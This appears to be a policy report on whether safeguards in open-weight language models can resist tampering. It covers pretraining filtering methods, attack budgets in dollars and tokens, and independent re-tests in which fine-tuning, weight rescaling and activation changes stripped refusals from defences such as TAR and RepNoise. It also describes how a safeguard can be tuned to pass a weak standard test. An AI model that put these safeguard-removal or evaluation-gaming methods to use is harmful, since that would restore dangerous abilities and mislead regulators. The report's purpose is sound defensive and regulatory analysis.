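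A method called GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. Every piece of training text carries a label. When the model trains on virology, GRAM switches on the virology module, which always learns from the text, while the network's shared core learns from it only some of the time. When the model trains on ordinary text, the core learns, and GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

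Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters standing in for dangerous subjects. They scored each model against an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.8 means the model did as well on a topic as the ordinary model did 80% of the way through its training, so lower scores mean better removal. GRAM scored 0.77 on the removed topics after the relevant modules were deleted, and 0.86 after fine-tuning. Filtering gave nearly the same scores, 0.78 and 0.87. An unlearning method went from 0.84 to 0.98, an almost complete recovery.

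The researchers then ran tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed more of the target knowledge as the models grew. However, the two largest sizes had only one training run each.

GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half of the training text labelled, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). This is probably because once a module has begun to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reported a similar advantage for an earlier version of the idea when labels contained errors. This may be the method's most useful property, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

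The tests were light as evidence of tamper resistance, though. The attacker had about half a million tokens on each subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, although it could train on them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover some of the knowledge, as it would from a filtered model. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

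GRAM saves less computation for open-weight releases than the paper's main figure suggests. It needed a fifth of the computation of filtering because the researchers wanted five versions of the model. A developer who wants only a public version without virology can filter the data once and train once. GRAM would save computation for a company that also wanted to offer the complete model to vetted customers on its own servers. The company would have to remove the modules before publishing the weights, since anyone who downloaded the model could switch the modules back on.

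### Filtering with active suppression

By October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) had described strict filtering of pretraining data as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. The study extended the method to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins.

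A month later Glarou and Jaggi improved on filtering alone. Their method, DETER, first removes the most medical fifth of the training text, with medicine again standing in for a dangerous subject. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on a sample of the removed text, so that the model gets worse at predicting such text. These backward steps can damage a finished model's general abilities, but they did much less harm when spread through pretraining.

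To compare methods, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU after filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
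| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. DETER's advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. The model with DETER made general predictions almost as well as one without any filtering, although it lost somewhat more biology knowledge than one with document filtering alone.

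Methods that act during pretraining are now clearly the best at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, and filtering combined with suppression did best in a direct comparison. That comparison covered only one harmless subject and models of about a billion weights or fewer. The attack also used only two million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what the largest model was pretrained on. When Glarou and Jaggi continued their attack well past that point, DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

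Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted attacks of up to 305 million tokens. The studies used different models, subjects and tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether theirs could answer questions about biothreats. A token count in a rule therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the test for deciding when the safeguard has failed.

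Filtering training data also has a theoretical limit. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that even a perfect filter, which leaves no trace of the excluded documents in the weights, does not determine how quickly the model could learn them afterwards. That depends partly on how the network is arranged internally and on what it has learned from permitted text. In one experiment, the researchers slowed an attack by changing some of the model's internal weights without changing its outputs. A developer could therefore prove that its filter had caught every dangerous document and still not know how quickly an attacker could teach the model that material.

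## How could the required resistance be stated in steps, data or dollars?

To set a fine-tuning budget, a regulator needs a definition of resistance and a unit for measuring it. Researchers mostly report training steps or tokens. Computation and money are better units for a rule because they can be compared across models of different sizes, but both can leave out much of what an attack requires.

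### The cheapest attack that works

A model's resistance is the lowest cost, over a stated family of attacks, at which its harmful ability passes a stated level. In symbols:

R(θ) = the minimum of cost(a) over all attacks a in the family F for which H(a(θ)) ≥ h and U(a(θ)) ≥ u

The model passes if R(θ) > B.

- θ is the set of released weights, and a(θ) is the model after attack a.
- F is the family of attacks that the rule covers, such as every kind of fine-tuning with any data and settings.
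- H measures harmful ability, for instance the share of dangerous requests that the model answers usefully, and h is the level that counts as failure.
- U measures general ability, and u is the least that an attacker would settle for.
- B is the fine-tuning budget, in the same unit as the cost.

Suppose testers try three attacks on a model. One costs $200 and restores the harmful ability, but it leaves the model incoherent, so it doesn't count. The other two succeed, at $900 and $2,500. The model's resistance, R, is then at most $900, so it fails under a budget of $1,000. It passes under a budget of $500, but this doesn't prove that it can resist every attack within that budget, because the attack family may contain a $300 attack that the testers never tried. Successful attacks only put an upper limit on R, while a developer who wants to prove resistance needs a lower limit, which is much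 harder to establish.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* states this definition formally in steps. Resistance is the smallest number of updates that any attack in the family needs to bring the model's average error on the harmful material down to a chosen level. If no attack in the family reaches that level, the resistance is infinite, but only against that family. The count starts after any preparation the attacker does, so a rule based on cost has to include the cost of preparation separately. The definition also averages over the random variation between runs of the same attack. An attacker can run it ten times and keep the best result, so a regulator might prefer to count an attack as successful if, say, one run in ten works.

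The types of attack a rule covers can matter more than the budget it sets. Casper and colleagues want evaluators to test fine-tuning as well as model editing, steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs) and pruning (deleting some of its weights). Some of these methods need little or no training. If the rule covers only fine-tuning, a model could pass with a high score even though attackers can easily remove its refusals with another method.

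A single pass mark also doesn't show what happens just beyond it. *A Few Steps Further* recommends plotting "cost curves" instead. It measures harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each attack to show how both change as the attacker keeps training. It also borrows a check from older research on fooling image classifiers and other models, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it succeeds more often. Few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds but not 1,000. A regulator could base the legal decision on a fixed attack budget and still require the whole curve, which would reveal a safeguard that holds for 2,000 steps but fails at 2,100.

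### What each unit leaves out

Steps are the easiest unit to report because training software already counts them. But a step is one adjustment of the weights, and the attacker decides how much text to use for each one. In O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, each of the 10,000 steps used about 30,000 tokens. An attacker who used a million tokens per step could train on about 33 times as much text within the same step limit. The learning rate, which affects how much each step changes the weights, makes a similar difference.

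An attacker can even speed up fine-tuning without changing what the model does beforehand. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, the model multiplies numbers produced by "query" weights by numbers produced by "key" weights. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every product the same, so the model gives the same answers, but it learns at a different rate because fine-tuning adjusts the individual weights.

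*Removing Information Content* reports the effect of rescaling the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models before fine-tuning. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on biology questions, the filtered model answered 58.5% of those questions correctly. With its weights rescaled first, it reached 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. On questions held back from training, the rescaled filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, at 54.0% against 60.0%. Rescaling the unfiltered model's weights in the other direction increased the number of steps it needed to reach 60% on the training questions from 125 to 225. The filtered model without rescaling needed 150.

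These short attacks, run three times each, show that a developer could improve a model's score under a step limit without removing any knowledge, and that an attacker could reverse the change in one pass over the weights. That is a good reason to keep steps out of a rule, or at least to include rescaling in the family of attacks. The results don't show how the much longer attacks would have gone.

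A budget can instead count training examples or tokens. Counting examples suits safeguards based on refusals, because few examples are needed to remove them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. Ten examples were enough in the attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service that *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites.

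Such counts don't measure the quality of the data, which determined success or failure in the tests of PATCHER. They are also ambiguous when data is repeated. The attacker in Roland and colleagues' tests could make up to 200 passes over half a million tokens, for a total of 100 million tokens processed. A rule would have to specify whether it limits the size of the dataset or the total processed.

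A token count also doesn't reflect how hard the data is to get. An attacker who wants to remove refusals may not need to collect any data, because people can prompt the safety-trained model to write the harmful examples itself, as Tse and colleagues note. Teaching virology to a model that never learned it takes accurate technical text and someone who can tell good text from bad. If an attacker had to pay specialists $50 for each of 1,000 worked examples, the data would cost $50,000, far more than the computing in most published attacks.

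Measuring an attack by its computation, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, allows a fairer comparison between small and large models. Regulators in the EU already use a number of operations as a marker for systemic risk. Computation alone doesn't account for data and labour, or for tampering that involves hardly any training.

Money can cover everything that an attacker has to buy:

total cost = (number of runs × chip-hours per run × price per chip-hour) + data + labour

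The number of runs matters because many attacks fail. Most of the 26 attacks on Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity safeguard did, and an attacker who didn't know which would work might have to pay for all 26. But once an attacker publishes the settings that worked, the next one pays for only one run. A regulator should therefore count the failed runs if it is worried about the first attacker but not if it is worried about imitators. Leaving them out gives a lower, more cautious estimate of resistance.

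The weakness of money as a unit is that prices change. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set limits of both 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, and the two would already have diverged. At November 2026 prices, that many operations would cost about $61 million on the assumptions used below.

Skill has no natural unit, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* ranks it in five levels. Someone at the lowest level types prompts into an existing service, someone at the second can run a model on their own equipment, and someone at the fourth is the first who can alter the weights directly. A rule could use such a scale to decide which attacks belong in the family. Relying on attackers to lack skill would be risky, because they can hire an engineer, follow a published script or get help from another AI model. Security laboratories that certify smart cards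 combine skill with time, equipment and other factors in one score.

### Converting tokens into dollars

Engineers estimate the computation for a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training takes about two operations per weight per token to run the text through the model and four more to work out how the weights should change. The example below assumes that one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, well below its advertised maximum. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November 2026.

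Suppose the 6.9-billion-weight model from *Deep Ignorance* is attacked with 300 million tokens, about as many as in the paper's longest attack. This takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million operations, or about 1.2 × 10^19. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one chip would need about 31,000 seconds, or 8.6 hours, which costs $25. The table compares this with the same attack on a model of 100 billion weights, and with the cost of training each model from scratch.

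| Job | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on 6.9 billion weights | 300 million | 8.6 | $25 |
| Attack on 100 billion weights | 300 million | 125 | $370 |
| Training 6.9 billion weights from nothing | 550 billion | 15,800 | $47,000 |
| Training 100 billion weights from nothing | 8 trillion | 3.3 million | $9.8 million |

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per weight. The last row assumes the same ratio for the larger model, but other developers use quite different ratios.

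In the most durable result for a language model described so far, the model resisted attacks that would each cost about $25 in rented computing. Casper and colleagues similarly write that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacks would also take little time. On a machine with eight chips, the attack on the small model would take a little over an hour, and the one on the large model about 16 hours.

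The estimates are rough. An attacker who trains only a small set of added weights does about a third less arithmetic. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. But a model of Inkling's size fills the memory of about 25 H100s before training starts, so an attacker can't run the job slowly on one cheap chip. The $370 figure also doesn't show whether a safeguard on a 100-billion-weight model would survive 300 million tokens of training.

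### The most that any safeguard can be worth

An attacker who finds a safeguard too expensive to remove can look for the same ability elsewhere. The protection a safeguard gives is therefore:

protection = the smaller of R(θ) and the cost of the cheapest alternative

The attacker's alternative might be to train a new model, download a different one or pay a human expert. The cost of training a new model limits how much resistance any safeguard can provide, because the attacker can always discard the released weights and start again. At $2.95 an hour, $10 million buys about 8.1 trillion tokens of training on a model with 100 billion weights, slightly more than the table's estimate for building such a model from scratch. No developer could therefore comply with a rule that required safeguards on this model to withstand $10 million of tampering.

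For the small model the limit is $47,000. No safeguard on a model of that size could meet a flat budget of $100,000, so a developer could release it only by showing that it was harmless without one. A regulator could avoid this by setting the budget as a fraction of the training cost. At 1%, the small model would have to withstand $470 of tampering and the large one $98,000. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used about 1/1,800 of the tokens in the model's original training, so even 1% would be far beyond what they tested. But attackers have the same amount of money whatever the developer spent, so if a cheap model is dangerous, a budget based on its training cost would protect the public very little.

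The useful limit on resistance is usually lower than the cost of full retraining, because most of a model's training text has nothing to do with weapons and an attacker can start from another model that already reads and reasons well. If an equally capable model without the safeguard is free to download, the safeguard provides almost no protection. A safeguard can be most valuable on a model that is well ahead of everything else available, because the alternatives are then expensive.

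### Choosing a budget from the attackers

Tse and colleagues sort people who might misuse an open-weight model into four types by what they can do to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* sorts attackers by money, with boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Neither source combines the two, but a regulator could, as in the table below. The last two columns show how many tokens each sum would buy if the attacker spent all of it on H100 time.

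| Attacker | What they can do | Illustrative budget | Tokens on 6.9 billion weights | Tokens on 100 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Use ready-made tools and published jailbreaks, without changing the weights | $1,000 | 12 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Skilled developer | Fine-tune and edit models with public tools on one machine | $50,000 | 590 billion | 41 billion |
| Professional team | Fine-tune all the weights and build systems around the model | $1 million | 12 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
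| Well-resourced actor | Match a developer's expertise, data and computing | $10 million | 120 trillion | 8.1 trillion |

The dollar boundaries are based on what past attackers spent. The taxonomy cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. These sums also paid for travel, equipment and materials, so an attacker with the same total would have less left for computing. But cheap plots may be common in the record partly because expensive ones are rare and hard to reconstruct. A cautious regulator would assume that an attacker could spend the whole sum on tampering.

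The budget should reflect the strongest group likely to publish a stripped model, rather than the typical misuser, because everyone else can use what that group publishes. One of the taxonomy's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has less than $1,000, several months and the use of a university laboratory, but little experience with AI. On the large model, $1,000 would pay for more than twice as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used. This person lacks the skill to use them, but could download a copy that a professional team had already stripped.

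This suggests requiring resistance to a professional team with a budget of around $1 million for a large model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with similar resources. States and other well-resourced actors might do more, but on a 100-billion-weight model a $10 million budget reaches the retraining limit. These actors could also build their own models, and they have less reason to share them with strangers.

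For the 100-billion-weight model, $1 million buys about 2,700 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used, and is about a tenth of the cost of training the model from scratch. The model could in principle meet a requirement to resist that much spending, but such resistance is far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The small model could not meet the requirement even in principle, because a skilled developer could train a replacement with $50,000.

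A complete budget would specify time, access and data as well as money. For the professional team, it might allow $1 million in total, three months, full access to the weights, any public dataset and $100,000 for specialists to prepare further data. Three months is realistic, since the middle half of 272 terrorism cases in the United States with usable dates took between about 20 and 95 days to plan.

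### Adjusting for changing prices

A budget written in operations or tokens becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper, because more people can afford to exceed it. If the regulator wants to keep out attackers with a given amount of money, the testers' allowance has to follow the price:

tokens allowed = budget in dollars ÷ current cost of training on one token

This makes the test correct on the day of release, but the weights stay public for years. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of g each year, a safeguard meant to keep out an attacker with budget B for T years must withstand an attack costing B × g^T at today's prices. For example, if costs halve every year, keeping out an attacker with $1 million for three years requires a safeguard that can withstand an $8 million attack today. That is about four-fifths of the cost of training the 100-billion-weight model from scratch. Training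 costs would probably fall as well, so requiring protection for many years soon runs into the limit set by the cost of retraining.

Chip rents have not been falling steadily. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. For the generation that includes the H100, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and only the oldest chips became cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips and providers changed over those two years, which may explain part of the movement. Even so, an automatic adjustment could easily have loosened the requirement. If the rent of an H100 rises from $2.50 to $2.95, $10 million buys 15% fewer tokens, and a model could pass a test that it would have failed before. The regulator could prevent this by letting the allowance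 rise but never fall, since rents may drop again after the weights are released.

The rule would also have to name its price series. For the same week in October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index based on actual transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53, 29% higher. SemiAnalysis publishes hourly figures, which for the H100 blend market prices with a survey of contracts (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). It also has a monthly index for one-year H100 rentals, which it opened to the public in *The Great GPU Shortage*. Short-term rental prices suit the rule better, because an attacker may need the chips for only a day.

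A futures market would give regulators another reference price. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange operator CME planned to list contracts that day on the rents of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. But Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have regulatory approval by then.

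Even a good index of hourly rents would miss part of the change in the cost of an attack. In late November a B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent, more than three times as much as an H100, but it does more work in that hour. The adjustment should therefore use the lowest price per useful operation on any chip an attacker can rent. No price index reflects better fine-tuning methods, which let an attacker get the same result with fewer operations, so the regulator would have to update the family of attacks as well as the price.

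## Why do many researchers think the methods and tests are too immature?

Whatever budget a regulator sets, someone has to test whether a safeguard meets it. When outside researchers repeated some of the developers' own tests, the defences usually did much worse. The results also cast doubt on the tests themselves, because small choices by the tester often decided whether a model passed.

### The same attacks, run again

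Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team at Princeton and Google, ran an early re-test of two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which first circulated in December 2024. The first defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated attacks. The second, RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

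Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the developers' released model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code used the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples differently for each run. The published results fell within the range they found, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

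TAR had the same weakness. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the model's score on a biosecurity test to about 45%, where guessing gives 25%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The best run of each scored above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score of about 70%, so an attacker could have broken the defence by repeating an attack.

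Other small changes had similar effects:

- **Training software.** With a widely used standard program in place of the developers' own, the attacks generally became more reliable. RepNoise then gave no more protection than having no defence.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** A modest change in how the learning rate varied during training turned an attack on TAR that sometimes failed into one that consistently recovered most of the knowledge.
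- **Prompt format.** An early version of TAR scored at about chance in the developers' question format. When the testers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

The prompt result is especially a problem for a regulator, because the model had kept knowledge that the official test did not detect. A later version of TAR fixed this problem but became too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

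RepNoise's and TAR's developers had described their methods as removing or unlearning harmful information. Qi and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the defended models on data without the harmful material. A hundred harmless examples were enough to undo much of RepNoise's protection against harmful questions. Training the TAR model on text that its developers had meant it to retain restored much of its biosecurity knowledge. Harmless text could not have taught the models the harmful material, so most of it must still have been in the weights.

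The developers of RepNoise had already noticed that its results depended on the random seed. In an appendix, they reported that with one seed the defence survived three passes through the attack data, while with another it failed after one pass at the same learning rate. They left averages over several seeds out of the main paper because of this "hyper sensitivity". In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reported the same problem when comparing RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON. Under one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores with three seeds were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. A test using only the first seed would have ranked RepNoise above BECON, although BECON did better on average.

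Averaging test results can also obscure the most effective attacks. The 2024 preprint on TAR reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same method on the same dataset with different settings. The kind of attack that worked best accounted for only two of the 28, so it barely affected the average.

### The attacker decides when to stop

*A Few Steps Further*, which first circulated in May 2026, examined a difficulty that remains even after testers have dealt with these problems. A defence may withstand the attack its developers tested, but they have to finish it before release. The attacker starts afterwards, with the defended weights in hand, and chooses how long to train. Developers can lengthen their own training in response, but only the attacker can keep training indefinitely.

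The study surveyed fifteen defences. Most try to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, and a few try to make harmful training destroy the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. All of them account for only a limited range of attacks. For example, a defence may protect against small changes to the weights or against a short simulated attack. Once further training takes the model beyond that limit, nothing maintains the protection.

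To test this, the researchers applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. Another model then rated the attacked models' answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts from 0 to 1, by how useful they would be to someone who wanted to do harm.

All 72 models were more harmful after further training than at release, with harmfulness scores rising by an average of 0.37. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one ended at 0.528. The table shows how much other combinations varied at that learning rate.

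| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, but the defence lowered the model's general ability score by about a third, from 0.664, before anyone attacked it. The defence might also have failed under a longer attack.

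The researchers ran each combination only once and used a single attack dataset. Given what Qi and colleagues found about random seeds, the individual figures are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 72 runs.

A release rule would set a finite attack budget, so a safeguard would only have to hold until that budget ran out. In most of these runs, harmfulness rose during the first third of the attack, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of this length cost tens of dollars, so these defences failed at a cost far too low to deter a professional team.

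### Nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench*, from February 2026, tested more kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five models with added defences. The nine kinds of attack were six forms of harmful fine-tuning, two of harmless fine-tuning, and one that alters a model's internal activity while it runs. For each model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%.

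Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on a general knowledge test.

All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale of harmfulness under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR did best among the defended models, and its highest harmfulness score was about 0.12 below the undefended version's. But its general knowledge score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap arose because the TAR model didn't give its answers in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

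The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four barely changed the average harmfulness of the two safety-trained models after malicious attacks. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability without preventing most of the harm. The seventh, TAR, helped slightly on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Larger models may be no safer. In preliminary tests without added defences, a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. However, *TamperBench* measured only whether models kept refusing, so its results are not evidence against safeguards that rely on the model lacking certain knowledge.

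Changes that involve no fine-tuning have also defeated some defences built to resist fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) made such changes to two kinds of defended model, and the rate of harmful answers rose to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test.

### One attack or a family of attacks

Testers can try only some of the possible attacks. A mathematical guarantee could in principle cover all of them. In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* showed that one obvious approach, proving that the released model contains no information about the dangerous subject, isn't enough to provide that guarantee.

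A certificate, in the paper's sense, is a number calculated from some property of the released model. If the number is 1,000, no attack the certificate covers can restore the harmful ability in fewer than 1,000 steps. A certificate may cover one attack with settings fixed in advance, or a family of attacks. If it covers a family, the number can't exceed the steps that the fastest attack in that family needs.

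The paper's simplest example is a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, and the forbidden knowledge is that the right answer equals x. The model outputs a × x, and its developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer.

An attacker now fine-tunes it. The training error is ½(a − 1)², which is smallest when a = 1, and each step changes the weight as follows:

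new a = a + learning rate × (1 − a)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a becomes 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and takes 22 steps to come within 0.1 of the right value. With a learning rate of 1, it reaches that value exactly in one step. The claim "this model withstands 21 steps" is therefore true for the slow attack but false for any family of attacks that includes the fast one.

Suppose a regulator based its certificate only on how much information a model's output still contains. Every model whose output contains none would get the same number, including this one, which an attacker can restore in a single step. So if the certificate has to hold for all such models, it can't guarantee that restoring one takes more than one step.

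The model recovers so quickly because its input already contains the answer, and training only has to teach it to output that answer. A real model that had learned cell biology and chemistry from permitted text might likewise need little further training in virology.

Another example from the paper shows how fragile a guarantee against one attack can be. A model with two weights, a and b, takes an input x and outputs a × b × x. One developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, and another releases it with both weights at 0, so both versions output 0 for every input. One training step completely repairs the first version. Ordinary training never changes the second, because changing either weight alone doesn't affect the output, so its resistance to that attack is infinite. But an attacker can first set b to 1 by hand, which turns the second version into the first, and then repair it with one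 training step.

The researchers found a similar effect in a small language model. They used unlearning to cut its accuracy on one task from about 92% to near chance. In one run, fine-tuning took 280 steps to restore the ability, but only 25 after they rescaled some of the weights in a way that left the model's answers unchanged. This was a single comparison, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

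The same paper suggests that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect", based on rescaling the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained. The attacks on the rescaled models were too short to support so strong a claim, and the rescaled filtered model still lagged on new questions. Elsewhere the paper makes the more defensible claim that its result limits "standalone certification" and leaves open how useful filtering is. A real guarantee would have to limit how much progress any permitted attack could make, and the paper doesn't provide one.

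### From weak methods to a weak rule

*A Few Steps Further* concludes that current defences shouldn't yet count as durable protection. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state". Tse and colleagues write that the tests can lead reviewers to overrate a safeguard, and Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether a model can resist tampering well enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

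The case against making tamper resistance a condition of release builds on these technical judgements and combines two opposite worries. If no safeguard survives a realistic attack, a competent tester will fail every model that depends on one, and the rule will be very strict. If the tests are unreliable, a model may pass because the tester used a lucky seed or a weak attack, and the rule will be too lax. Casper and colleagues worry that the lack of common tests encourages developers to game evaluations with "superficial safeguards".

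A failed test is much more trustworthy than a pass, because an attack that nobody tried might still succeed. TAR and RepNoise were reported to pass but failed when re-tested. The immaturity of the tests is therefore a strong reason not to accept a pass as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason to disregard a failure.

One reply is that data filtering has held up better. Most of the failures above involve refusals or unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites O'Brien and colleagues' results in favour of filtering, and Tse and colleagues count it among the most durable defences available. The evidence against TAR doesn't justify dismissing every method. But the main evidence for filtering comes from the people who developed it, and TAR also looked strong when the main evidence for it came from its own developers.

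Casper and colleagues list several unknowns about filtering. More capable models may learn from fewer examples, so they may need more thorough filtering. They might also pick up dangerous abilities from harmless text. It is also unclear how much the need to find training data would hold an attacker back. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that an attacker could get another AI model to do the engineering, so a safeguard would mainly add to the cost. The essay credits filtering with the biggest advance so far but still calls the barriers "frighteningly low".

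Researchers can also standardise the tests. Qi and colleagues recommend repeating each attack with different seeds, using several measures of safety and designing attacks for the particular defence. *TamperBench* automates the search for effective attack settings, and *A Few Steps Further* recommends running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. These steps would prevent many of the mistakes in the early studies.

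But developers can tune a defence to a standard test. *TamperBench* demonstrated this by tuning a defence called Booster to resist one deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps. On one model, this cut harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version tested still scored at least 0.82. A regulator that used only the weak attack would have approved a safeguard that offered almost no protection against a serious attacker.

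Testers could avoid this by inventing new attacks for each model, though their results would then be harder to compare. Casper and colleagues note that trying every attack would take too much computation, and that researchers don't yet know which attacks testers can safely skip. The Centre for Future Generations wants release decisions to rest on concrete, testable criteria and safeguards to work outside idealised conditions. These aims currently conflict, because a fixed list of attacks is easy to write into a rule but is itself an idealised condition.

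The reply that failed tests still inform release decisions is the most convincing of the three. OpenAI was able to strip the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, which showed that the case for releasing it had to rest on what the model could do without them. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test came within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

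Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed, so failing a durability test matters more as models improve. They consider durable safeguards an unsolved problem, but they still call it necessary to test a model's worst-case capabilities under hostile fine-tuning before an open release. If those tests showed that the model was dangerous without its safeguards, a regulator could block the release on that evidence without trusting anyone's claim that a safeguard had passed.

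## Which models should have to meet the requirement?

Testing what a model can do without its safeguards takes skilled staff and, for a large model, a lot of computing. For most downloadable models that effort would be wasted, because they have little dangerous ability even without safeguards. Most proposals therefore apply strict conditions only to models above a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a field such as biology or cyberattack.

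The two most detailed schemes come from China. DeepSeek grades each model against the best ones already available. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, sort models into zones according to how much risk remains. Under their framework, a model that would outperform the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below the frontier needs only a simplified evaluation.

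### A lower threshold for open weights

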